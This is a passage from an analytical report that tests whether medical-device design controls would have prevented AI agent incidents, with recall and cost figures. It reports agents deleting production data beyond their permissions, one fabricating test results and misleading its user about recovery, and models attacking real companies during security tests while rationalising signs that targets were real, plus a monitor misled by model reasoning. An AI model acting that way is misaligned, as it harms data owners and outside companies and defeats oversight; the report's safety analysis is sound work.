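1. Was the hazard foreseeable from the design alone? The answer can use only what the team knew beforehand, such as the agent's tools, its permissions and the data within its reach.
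2. Would the standard procedure have required a control? A particular step of FMEA or STPA has to lead to the hazard. It is not enough that somebody could have thought of it.
3. Would verification have exposed the fault? The test has to follow from a requirement that the team would have written anyway.
4. What would still have slipped through?

These questions limit hindsight bias but do not remove it, because anyone answering them already knows which hazard to look for. A team working before the incident would have had dozens of other hazards to consider. Even the hospital teams that Shebl and colleagues studied overlooked omitted doses, a common error. A better experiment would mix the original designs with designs of agents that caused no trouble, and give them all to analysts who had never heard of the incidents.

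The known cases are also an uneven sample. Companies and newspapers report deletions that happened, and rarely the ones that a permission blocked.

### Agents that deleted live data

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page says the agent had reportedly received repeated instructions not to make changes, and that it also fabricated test results and data. According to SFist (2025), the agent wrote that it had disregarded a directive to show all proposed changes before making them. It then wrote to Lemkin that a rollback to an earlier state would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually.

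The hazard was foreseeable from the design because an agent meant for development work could send commands to the live production database. In STPA, analysts ask when a delete command would cause a loss, and the answer here does not depend on how good the model is. Losing a customer's data is severe enough to require a control, but the freeze was only an instruction to the model. A tester could have found the gap in one attempt by telling the agent to delete a dummy record from a production database.

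Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible", which is nearly a testable requirement. The company then automatically separated development databases from production ones, improved its rollback and worked on a planning-only mode for the agent. Separate databases would have saved the data, but they would not have stopped the agent from inventing test results or misleading Lemkin about recovery, which might have led a more trusting user to give up on the data.

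In mid-December 2025, Amazon's agent Kiro caused a 13-hour interruption to AWS Cost Explorer, which shows cloud customers what they are spending. The type of failure is disputed. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that the tools involved had operator-level permissions and that Amazon had not required a second engineer's review. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls, which it says can cause trouble with any developer tool, and has since made peer review mandatory for production access. It calls the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting AWS entirely false.

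Both sides can be right about the cause. The 2006 edition of IEC 62304 told device makers to assume that the software will fail. Engineers who assume this take the agent's bad decision as given and ask what was in place to stop it. Amazon's new safeguard follows that logic. But the company's explanation, which TechRadar quotes as "user error, not AI error", leaves out why the permission mattered. An engineer with the same access might well have hesitated before deleting a system that customers were using.

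Responsibility for the deletion at Crane's company, PocketOS, is harder to assign. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, used the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and kept its database with the cloud provider Railway. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account. While working on something unrelated, the agent decided that a deletion would help. It found an access token, a kind of stored password, on the user's machine and used it to delete the production data. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* adds that the backups kept with the data were also deleted. Railway restored everything after an outage of more than 30 hours.

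Railway's dashboard already delayed every such deletion by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds. Its programming interface, which scripts and agents use, deleted immediately. Abdelwahab says Railway has always believed that every action can be undone. If the company had written this down as a requirement and traced it to tests, it would have found that the programming interface either had no test or failed it. Finding the fault this way would have required no knowledge of AI. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

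The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway offered tokens with narrower access, but Abdelwahab concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. A hazard analysis that started from the agent's official tools would not have included the token, because it was not one of them. PocketOS, Cursor and Railway each controlled part of the arrangement, and any one of them could have analyzed only its own part.

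The same weakness could affect the storage-cleanup agent. Its developer gave it five tools and used RC-1 to restrict deletion. If a project note it reads contains an administrator's password, and the agent can open other connections, it can bypass RC-1 by a route missing from the traceability matrix. The analysis therefore has to cover everything the agent can read and connect to, not just its listed tools.

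The pattern also occurs outside software firms. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season.

### Bad advice that a person acted on

In a 2026 incident at Meta, an engineer used an internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. As Bonifield reported for The Verge, the agent also posted a public reply on its own initiative, and its advice was wrong. The advice led to employees having unauthorised access to company and user data for almost two hours. Meta says nobody mishandled user data.

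The developer could have stopped the agent from posting without approval by making it save a draft instead, and one test would have confirmed that it did. A small program like RC-1 cannot check the quality of the advice, because that takes judgement. An FMEA would probably have included "gives wrong advice", the most obvious way such an agent can fail, but the likely control would have been a person reading the answer. In this case a person did read the answer and relied on it. Requiring a second approval before anyone changes access to user data would have been a better safeguard, and it would also have protected the data from bad human advice.

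### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can attack computer systems. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models entered real companies' systems during such exercises. The prompts described the exercises as simulations with no internet access, but the test environments, all built by an outside firm called Irregular, were connected to the internet.

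| Model | Consequence | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January 2026) | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with the fictional target's name, and took user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
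| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept stating that everything was simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described the first three cases the company found as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It traced the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. By September the company had changed its view, and it now also attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

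Anthropic reached this view partly by rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts with the evidence altered. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model, which had stopped by itself the first time, continued its attack in most of the reruns. A written statement of which systems were in scope would therefore probably have helped more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5.

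In the permission failure, the model's task was to attack, the companies had switched off the safeguards that come with released models, and isolation from the internet was the main barrier left. Anyone analysing that design would have to consider what happens if the barrier is missing. A tester could have verified the isolation in seconds by trying to reach an outside website from inside the environment. Anthropic says that validating every internet path beforehand could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, and that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence.

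Problems with the models' judgement are harder to catch in testing. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal the problem, and running more of them might not have helped. The July review covered 141,006 test runs and found six that ended in a break-in, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk, a test of 3,000 runs would have an 88 per cent chance of finding no break-ins.

The right scenario would have revealed the problem within a few runs. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no solution inside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, so two runs would have had about a 96 per cent chance of showing at least one. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took such actions in roughly 30 per cent of runs, so nine runs would have given about the same chance. Anthropic is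 cautious about these rates because the newer models acted only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

The difficult step was thinking of the scenario. An FMEA of the test environment could plausibly have led to it, because "the target machine is offline" is an ordinary failure to list, and the analyst must then record its effect. But an analyst might not have written "the model attacks somebody else", which seems more obvious in hindsight.

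### The same fault at Meta and Google

Meta's model Muse Spark also entered another company's systems during a test. Gold reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that a Meta spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave the model internet access. Meta promised a full account, but its early statements contain too little detail to judge the model's reasoning.

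Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the fictional target again shared its name with a real company, and that the model stopped once it identified the companies as real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that it reportedly retrieved no information from them. Irregular said that the cause was the same as in the other AI companies' incidents and that it had fixed all known problems.

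One supplier's mistake thus affected three customers. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, so each side had different expectations of how the tests would run. Of the design controls, the design plan might have helped the most here. If the plan had named one person to confirm that the environment was sealed, the companies would at least have found out that nobody was checking.

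OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts this with the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic. A tester who checked OpenAI's environment for an open connection would have found none and signed the record.

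In another incident, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions. Verifying isolation did not apply because the model was not meant to be isolated, so only a clear scope and live monitoring could have helped.

### When the test itself does the harm

Testing a medical device seldom harms anyone, because most of it happens on a bench with no patient involved. Design controls therefore treat testing as a way to find hazards rather than a source of them. Clinical trials are the exception, and they have separate rules on consent and outside approval. A cybersecurity exercise for an AI model looks like a bench test, but it can harm outside companies that don't know about it.

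The test environment therefore needs its own hazard analysis. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets rules for outside testers that amount to the results of such an analysis. The table groups the main rules by hazard and adds two checks that are not among them, a second reader for the prompt and a test of the monitor.

| How the test could do harm | Control | Check |
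|---|---|---|
| The environment is connected to the internet | Allow no outside connection except to the model itself | Verify the configuration before every evaluation |
| The model finds a flaw in the isolation | Strengthen the isolation | Under close supervision and offline, have the model try to escape, then stop and report |
| The target is offline or the task is impossible | Run only tasks that have a solution | Confirm beforehand that the task can be solved |
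| The model cannot tell which systems it may attack | State the targets, permitted actions and limits in the prompt | Have a second person read the prompt |
| The model goes out of scope during a run | Monitor the run live and end it | Send a harmless out-of-scope request and see whether the run ends |

Anthropic also tells testers to phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat any real system it reaches as part of the simulation.

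The monitor should not depend on the model's own account. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour when run on transcripts of the three incidents the company had studied in depth. A separate monitor that read the models' reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case, the most serious one, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. RC-1 avoids this weakness because it never reads the agent's reasons.

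Realistic test data makes the hazard worse. The developer of the storage-cleanup agent has good reason to build TEST-1 from real usage records and project notes, so that the agent is less likely to recognise a test. But those notes could contain a working password for the live databases. If the agent could reach the databases with RC-1 switched off, and attempted a wrong deletion once in 1,000 runs, the 3,000 runs of TEST-1 would delete about three of them on average, with a 95 per cent chance of deleting at least one. The developer should remove passwords from the copied records and notes, and confirm before each batch that the test account cannot connect to anything live.

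During a month-long freeze in spring 2026, Anthropic flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in which it trains its models, for faults that included broken tasks and tasks that rewarded cheating. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic then trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, and in simulations this model tried to break out and attack other systems. A company that makes a model may therefore be able to improve the model's judgement by controlling the quality of its training tasks, though Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the reasoning of Mythos 5. An agent's developer buys the finished model, so it cannot control those tasks.

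### Counts of agent failures

Individual incidents do not show which failures are common. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published an early attempt to find out, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which covers systems in which several agents share a job. The researchers read traces, the step-by-step records of what the agents did, and identified 14 types of failure in three categories. To check the labels, three people independently sorted 15 traces. They agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

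*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes the shares from a version of the study that covered more than 200 traces from seven systems. Cemri and colleagues later revised the figures, and the models are now old, so the shares are mainly of historical interest.

| Category | Share of failures | What a requirement or check could do |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 41.8% | Replace a vague task or role with a testable one, though some agents disobeyed clear instructions |
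| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | Fix the format of messages and require confirmation, but not make an agent use what it receives |
| Task verification | 21.3% | Require an independent check before the system declares the job finished |

The first and last categories together make up 63 per cent. Better requirements and final checks would have addressed only some of the failures in those categories, because agents ignore instructions and checks miss errors. MAST also counts a run as a failure only if the system does not achieve its task, so, like most agent benchmarks, it captures little of the kind of harm in the incidents above.

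A newer paper, *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, cites a catalogue of 63 documented failures in live use, including endless loops, unlimited retries and overspent budgets. These are the easiest failures for design controls to prevent, because a developer can set a limit on attempts or spending and have an ordinary program enforce it. The catalogue concentrates on runaway use, so it cannot show what share of all agent failures such limits would stop.

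*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies failures by cause and allows several causes per failure, because causes often interact. It covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, and it uses language models for part of the classification. It also warns that people could misuse this kind of taxonomy by adding superficial monitoring that makes an unreliable system look trustworthy. A traceability matrix that nobody reads could also make a system look more reliable than it is.

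### The incidents against the controls

Most of the incidents above also had more than one cause. The agent at PocketOS made a bad decision, and the token and the missing delay turned it into an outage. The table therefore lists permission and configuration faults separately from errors in the model's judgement.

The ratings are judgements made for this report. "Likely" means that a team doing the step conscientiously would probably have found the fault before it caused harm. "Possibly" means that finding it would have depended on who did the work and how widely they looked, and "not caught" means that the team would probably have missed it at that step. Hindsight bias is most likely to affect the ratings for the internet connection, because they are based on the assumption that the team would have analysed the test environment as well as the product.

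| Fault | Hazard analysis | Traceability matrix | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permission and configuration** | | | |
| Replit: development agent could delete live data | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Amazon: broad permissions and no second review | Likely | Likely | Possibly |
| PocketOS: Railway's interface deleted without delay | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| PocketOS: token gave access to the whole account | Possibly | Not caught | Possibly |
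| Meta's internal agent: could post without approval | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Anthropic, Meta and Google: test environment open to the internet | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| OpenAI: unknown flaw in a sealed environment | Likely | Not caught | Possibly |
| **The model's judgement** | | | |
| Replit: ignored the freeze and gave false information | Likely | Possibly | Possibly |
| PocketOS: chose deletion to solve an unrelated problem | Possibly | Not caught | Possibly |
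| Meta's internal agent: gave wrong advice | Likely | Not caught | Possibly |
| Anthropic: models explained away signs that targets were real | Possibly | Not caught | Not caught |

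## What the controls have achieved and cost in medical devices

When the FDA added design controls to its rules in 1996, it forecast that the new regulation would cost device makers $81.9 million a year, including $57.5 million for design controls. In return, it expected 36 to 44 fewer deaths and 484 to 677 fewer serious injuries a year. Device makers have worked under the controls since the late 1990s, so the forecast can be compared with actual results, although the evidence is poor.

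### The 1996 forecast

Dividing the cost by the number of deaths avoided gives $1.9 million to $2.3 million per death. According to GAO's 1996 review for Congress, *Medical Devices Current Good Manufacturing Practice Final Rule and Quality System Regulation*, the FDA valued each avoided death at $5 million. At that value, the avoided deaths alone were worth $180 million to $220 million a year, more than twice the cost.

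This calculation omits serious injuries, to which the FDA did not assign a dollar value, and malfunctions that only wasted a treatment. It also omits the $29 million a year that the agency expected makers to save on recalls, which would lower the cost per death prevented to between $1.2 million and $1.5 million. However, some patients would wait longer for a device or never get it. The FDA's contractor, Eastern Research Group (ERG), accepted that the cost might discourage firms from pursuing products with small or uncertain profits, but judged that it would not substantially slow innovation.

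The FDA's *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996) sets out how ERG estimated the harm avoided, starting from reports for 1991:

| Step | Deaths | Serious injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by a device failure | 164 | 2,211 |
| Caused by its design (30 per cent) | 49 | 663 |
| Preventable by design controls (73 per cent) | 36 | 484 |
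| Preventable, allowing for unreported cases | 43 | 677 |

The upper figure of 44 deaths comes from a separate calculation, in which the FDA matched deaths to devices that makers later recalled.

Both percentages are open to doubt. The FDA had blamed inadequate design controls for 30 per cent of recalls from 1988 to 1991, and ERG assumed that the same share applied to deaths and injuries. (The agency's earlier figure of 44 per cent covered different years.) The 73 per cent came from a panel of engineers and regulatory specialists, who reviewed about 100 design-related recalls and judged whether design controls could have prevented each one. They already knew how the devices had failed, so hindsight bias may have raised their estimate.

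The regulation would cover its $81.9 million cost even if it prevented far fewer deaths than forecast. At $5 million per avoided death, it would need to prevent about 16 deaths a year, which is a third of the 49 design-related deaths rather than the forecast three-quarters.

### Whether the forecast came true

No published study seems to have checked the forecast. When the FDA replaced the regulation in 2024, it described the 1996 requirements as effective but did not estimate how many deaths or recalls they had prevented.

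The forecast for recalls allows a rough check. Makers reported an average of 359 recalls a year from 1988 to 1991, 107 of them design-related. ERG expected the controls to prevent 67 of those 107. If nothing else had changed, 40 of the remaining 292 recalls, or 14 per cent, would have been design-related.

Later figures are higher. HealthExec's *Software-related Device Recalls Spike* cites an FDA evaluation of recalls from 2005 to 2009 among devices cleared through the 510(k) pathway. The evaluation attributed 23 per cent of the recalls to design flaws and a further 18 per cent to software. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) counted 43,100 recalls of 510(k) devices. Device design accounted for 14 per cent and software design for 7 per cent, while another quarter had causes listed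 as "other" or still under investigation.

This is weak evidence against the forecast, because the categories differ from those of 1996. Design faults could also still cause a large share of recalls if makers had reduced manufacturing faults just as much. But neither set of figures shows the fall that ERG expected.

### Software's share of recalls

Software causes a larger share of recalls than it did before the controls. Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2013) examined 5,294 recalls from 2006 to 2011 and attributed 778 to software. MedTech Intelligence's *Q3 Medical Device Recalls Increase 36%, Software Issues Remain Top Reason* and the trade magazine 24x7 report more recent counts from Sedgwick, a company that helps firms manage recalls.

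| Period | Software's share | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1998 | 8% | Recalls analysed by the FDA |
| 1994–2000 | Never above 4%, except in 1999 | Hazards and recalls in the database of ECRI, a patient-safety organisation |
| 2005–2009 | About 18% | Recalls of 510(k) devices |
| 2006–2011 | 15% | Device recalls, with duplicates removed |
| July–September 2021 | 17% | US device recalls |
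| April–June 2025 | 18% (44 of 251) | US device recalls |
| January–March 2026 | 11% (24 of 219) | US device recalls |

The rows use different definitions, so only the broad pattern is reliable. Software's share rose in the 2000s and has mostly stayed between a tenth and a fifth since. The drop in early 2026 may not last, because the share was 13 per cent in the first quarter of 2025 and rose in the second.

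In the data that Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed, software faults caused 64 per cent of the computer-related recalls but accounted for only 19 per cent of the devices affected. Faults in hardware, batteries, sensors and displays affected about three times as many devices as software faults did.

The most serious recalls have also increased. 24x7 reported that makers began 36 recalls in the FDA's highest risk category between April and June 2025, the most in any quarter for 20 years. Craven (2026) reports in *FDA sees uptick in class I recalls in 2025* that an FDA official told a conference the agency was not happy about the trend.

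### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025). Makers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3 per cent), some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. A single fault in several products could count as several events. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the events.

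Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43 per cent) happened within a year of the FDA's clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. By contrast, an FDA report found that most products recalled since 2010 had been on sale for more than five years, according to Citeline's *Paradoxical FDA Recalls Report Credits Industry Collaboration For Improved Quality*. Part of the difference may be because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall, so early recalls make up more of the total.

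Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation, meaning no reported test on patients or on existing patient data, had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. The researchers relied on public summaries, which may have left out tests that some makers did. The link with company type was stronger, as devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall.

A newer study found a weaker link between missing evidence and recalls. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, and makers recalled 43 of them. At any given time, devices with missing information on clinical studies were an estimated 1.39 times as likely to be recalled as those with published studies. But the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference.

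Software causes a much larger share of recalls among AI devices than among other devices. Chen and colleagues attributed 46 per cent of AI device recalls to software, compared with 9 per cent for 510(k) devices in general. A smaller count in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* put the share at 75 per cent, including recalls for faults that lost scans or sent them to several patients. Many AI devices are almost entirely software, so a high share is expected and does not by itself mean that their makers were careless.

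### Why recall counts cannot settle the question

Recall data include only the failures that got past the controls. If a hazard analysis leads a maker to fix a pump before selling it, no database records the success. If design controls stopped three out of four dangerous software faults while makers sold four times as many software products, the number of recalls would stay the same, and the controls would appear to have had no effect.

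Better controls can increase recalls, because a manufacturer that investigates complaints thoroughly will find faults that a careless one misses. The industry has also grown. The FDA counted 7,237 establishments when it issued the 1996 regulation, and by 2023 about 10,300 American and 15,000 foreign establishments were subject to the regulation that replaced it.

To measure the effect of the controls, researchers would need similar devices made without them. The 1996 regulation created a possible comparison group by exempting almost all low-risk devices, such as simple hand-held instruments. Researchers could compare the rate of design-related recalls per device on sale before and after 1998 in both groups. If the rate fell by anything like 73 per cent among covered devices and stayed level among exempt ones, that would be good evidence for the controls.

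Chance would affect the comparison because low-risk devices had only about 15 design-related recalls a year. Many exporters had also adopted similar international standards before 1998, which would make the change look smaller. A large company that builds many AI agents could run a cleaner experiment by choosing at random which teams adopt the controls first, then comparing the teams' failures.

### Therac-25

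The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, and at least three of them died. The FDA had no design control rules at the time. The accidents, which Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner investigated, are a clear example of the harm such rules are meant to prevent.

The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine could treat a patient with a weak electron beam or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger beam at a metal target, which stood between the beam and the patient. In Texas in 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the setting to electrons. The software registered only part of the change, and the machine fired the strong beam with no target in place. It displayed only "Malfunction 54". The operator was used to minor faults and pressed the key to proceed, which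 gave the patient a second dose.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had a similar software fault, but separate hardware stopped the beam from firing in a dangerous state. The designers of the Therac-25 left out that hardware and relied on the software. Kim attributes the deaths to reusing software from an earlier machine without fully checking for incompatibilities.

The company's hazard analysis in 1983 failed because it left out software errors, so a rule that merely required a hazard analysis would not have been enough. The later practice of assuming that the software will fail would have led the designers to see that nothing else protected the patient from the strong beam. The storage-cleanup agent's developer would make the same mistake by removing RC-1 because the model had behaved well in tests.

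### Infusion pumps

Infusion pumps have continued to fail under design controls. Alemzadeh and colleagues describe a recall of 7,152 insulin pumps. In 2008 the maker warned patients about the pump, whose battery cap could briefly lose contact with the battery compartment. The pump then lost power and reset, which could stop the insulin and let the patient's blood sugar rise dangerously.

An FMEA would ordinarily include a loose battery contact. The maker either overlooked it or chose a control that did not work, and testing did not reveal the problem before sale. The weak step was therefore probably hazard analysis or verification, though recall notices seldom give enough detail to tell which. Alemzadeh and colleagues count battery faults as computer failures because a safety-critical device should detect a loss of power and protect the patient.

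The same weakness appears in other pumps. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* examined recalls in the FDA's most serious category and identified 72 direct causes. Of these, 45 were hardware failures, 17 were software failures, and only eight involved how the device interacted with its operator or patient. The FDA most often gave device design as the underlying cause.

### Smiths Medical's syringe pumps

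A syringe pump slowly pushes a drug from a syringe into a patient. Smiths Medical recalled about 86,000 of its Medfusion 3500 and 4000 syringe pumps over software problems, according to Ketryx, which sells compliance software to device makers. Ketryx also says software problems had led to recalls of the two models every other year since 2020.

In late 2021, the FDA sent the company a warning letter about systemic problems with its design validation. This makes validation the step with the clearest evidence of failure, although the letter does not prove that poor validation caused any particular software fault. Recalls continued after the letter. An inspection that finds a weak process does not quickly make the product safe, because the maker still has to find the faults already in its software and update thousands of pumps in hospitals.

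### Paper compliance

A company can have a complete design history file and still have done little of the thinking it is meant to record. This can happen when staff write the records afterwards, as Cleland-Huang found with trace links. A hazard analysis written the week before release tends to list only hazards the design already handles, because changing the design would delay the launch. An auditor can look for this by comparing dates. If the storage-cleanup agent's developer approved the pass mark for TEST-1 the day after the test ended, the result means much less, even though the file is complete.

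Another fault is failing to revise the design controls when a product changes. Sindavalam, an engineer who has led device development, describes companies whose risk assessments went out of date this way, and software updates that introduced new errors because nobody had fully traced the requirements to the code or the tests. These are a practitioner's observations, without figures. They are consistent with *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, which found that each additional approved modification a year was associated with a 28 per cent higher risk of recall. The study does not establish that the modifications caused the recalls, since makers may modify troubled devices more often.

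The hardest fault to see is a test that confirms the wrong requirement. Suppose a maker requires an AI tool to detect 95 per cent of fractures in a set of X-rays from one hospital. The tool passes, and every record is accurate. At another hospital with older scanners, it misses one fracture in five. Somebody has to question the requirement itself, as with the 30 days in REQ-1, and ask whether the test images resemble those the tool will be used on, because more documentation of the same test would not help.

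### What compliance costs

The best recent cost figures come from the FDA's 2024 rule change. The agency forecast that the industry would save a net $532 million a year by no longer complying separately with FDA rules and the international standard.

That figure depends mainly on the assumption in FDA's cost analysis, *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments*, that ending the duplication would reduce compliance work by 10 per cent. The agency's experts thought the reduction could be from 5 to 25 per cent, which gives savings of $270 million to $1.35 billion before costs. The forecast is also not evidence that the remaining 90 per cent of the work prevents harm.

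The analysis is more useful for its estimates of the time that design controls take. The table combines the FDA's hours with its 2022 wage rates, which the agency doubled to cover overheads.

| Employees at the site | Hours a year on design controls | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10–19 | 431 | $49,000 |
| 20–99 | 1,460 | $166,000 |
| 100–249 | 3,049 | $348,000 |
| 250 or more | 8,263 | $950,000 |

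At the smallest of these sites, verification takes 249 of the 431 hours. The FDA took these figures from its 1996 analysis, so they do not reflect newer software tools or more complicated devices.

The controls cost small firms more relative to their size. The 1996 regulation was expected to cost sites with fewer than 20 employees 1.36 per cent of the value of their shipments, compared with 0.01 per cent for those with 250 or more. Larger firms could spread the cost over more sales and already did more of the required work. The 2024 change also favours larger firms. The FDA assumed that 5,352 very small American makers had never followed the international standard, so they would pay to switch and save nothing.

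Delay is harder to quantify. Some firms warned the FDA in the 1990s that the controls would slow innovation, and the agency replied that better quality and efficiency would lessen the effect. ERG reported that most industry experts expected faster development, because designers and factory staff would have to work together earlier. Neither the firms nor the experts had measured the effect on development time.

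### Letting AI write the documents

AI could remove much of the cost for small firms. St John Lynch, Mc Hugh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Change Management*, describe an agent that assesses proposed changes to AI-enabled medical devices. The assessment has 35 sections, on topics such as the software's safety class, risk management and cybersecurity. In a case study of one start-up, MemoryTell, they report that the agent cut assessment time by 68 per cent and raised document completeness from 62 to 98 per cent. People still made the clinical and regulatory decisions.

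This could improve safety as well as save money. A firm with 15 employees may skip an assessment that takes a week but do one that takes two days. An agent can also check every row of a traceability matrix after each change, a tedious task that people often neglect.

But language models can supply completeness more easily than any other quality. A model told to complete the traceability matrix might fill the blank cell beside HAZ-2 with "periodic review of retained snapshots", although nobody has agreed to do the review. The entry would hide the gap, as a false trace link does.

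The effort of writing the paperwork is also part of what makes it effective. An engineer who has to explain in writing why a deletion is safe may realise halfway through that it isn't, but may not notice the problem when approving a fluent draft. The case study covers one company and does not measure whether the agent's assessments found more real hazards. A better test would plant several hazards in a design, have one group write its own analysis and another review an AI draft, and compare how many hazards each group found.

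Until somebody does that, it is safer for people to write the requirements and the first list of hazards. The model can then look for omissions, keep the links up to date and format the records. It should leave a cell blank when it has no evidence for an entry.

### What the controls would cost for the storage-cleanup agent

The estimate below starts from the FDA's figure for a small device maker and assumes that the agent's developer also needs 431 hours in the first year, at the same average rate of $113 an hour. A two-month delay costs $12,000, because the company keeps paying $50 a month for each of 120 unused databases.

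| Cost | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Design control work (431 hours, then 150) | $48,800 | $17,000 |
| Building RC-1 (80 hours) | $9,000 | – |
| Test runs (3,600 at $2, then twice a year for new models) | $7,200 | $14,400 |
| Two months' delay | $12,000 | – |
| **Total** | **$77,000** | **$31,400** |

The controls cost an average of $46,600 a year over three years. On the earlier assumptions, the agent would make 26 wrong deletions a year without a safeguard, and about 1.3 with RC-1 if one wrong attempt in 20 also defeated the check. The controls would prevent about 24.7 wrong deletions a year and pay for themselves if the average one cost more than about $1,900 ($46,600 ÷ 24.7). That is roughly 17 hours of staff time, so preventing even interruptions that staff can undo might justify the expense.

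The comparison overstates the benefit of the controls, however, because a sensible developer would build some kind of check even without a formal process. Suppose the developer writes a quick version of RC-1 for the same $9,000 and it stops nine in ten wrong deletions. The full process then costs an extra $43,600 a year and prevents only 1.3 more wrong deletions.

| Compared with | Extra cost a year | Wrong deletions prevented a year | Loss per deletion at which the controls pay |
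|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard, one wrong attempt in 1,000 runs | $46,600 | 24.7 | $1,900 |
| No safeguard, one wrong attempt in 10,000 runs | $46,600 | 2.47 | $18,900 |
| A quick version of RC-1, one wrong attempt in 1,000 runs | $43,600 | 1.3 | $33,500 |

On these assumptions, a company whose agent deletes only spare test data should build only the quick check. A company that could lose payroll records or a year's invoices has a much stronger case for the full process, since one such loss could easily cost more than $33,500.

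The result depends heavily on how much useful work RC-1 prevents. If RC-1 is so strict that the company keeps 100 unused databases for a year, storage costs another $60,000, more than the entire process. Getting owners to answer the agent's messages could therefore save more money than cutting the paperwork.

AI drafting could raise or lower the break-even point. If it saved 68 per cent of the 431 hours, the average cost would fall by about $11,000 a year, and the controls would break even against the quick check at a loss of $25,000 per wrong deletion instead of $33,500. That saving is optimistic, because much of the time goes on testing. If the drafted analysis also missed a hazard that caused one extra wrong deletion every two years, the break-even loss would rise to about $41,000, making the controls a worse investment than they were without AI drafting.

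## How AI companies' practice and AI law compare with design controls

The storage-cleanup agent runs on a model that its supplier has tested at length, so the agent's developer might hope that much of the work is done. Leading AI companies publish system cards, which report a model's test results, and safety frameworks, which explain how they decide whether a model is safe enough to train or release. European law and three American states now require parts of this, or soon will.

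### Company documents beside a design file

The table compares what Anthropic and OpenAI publish with the parts of a device maker's design file. Anthropic's main documents are the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the *Risk Report* (2026). OpenAI's are the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The ratings are judgements based only on public documents.

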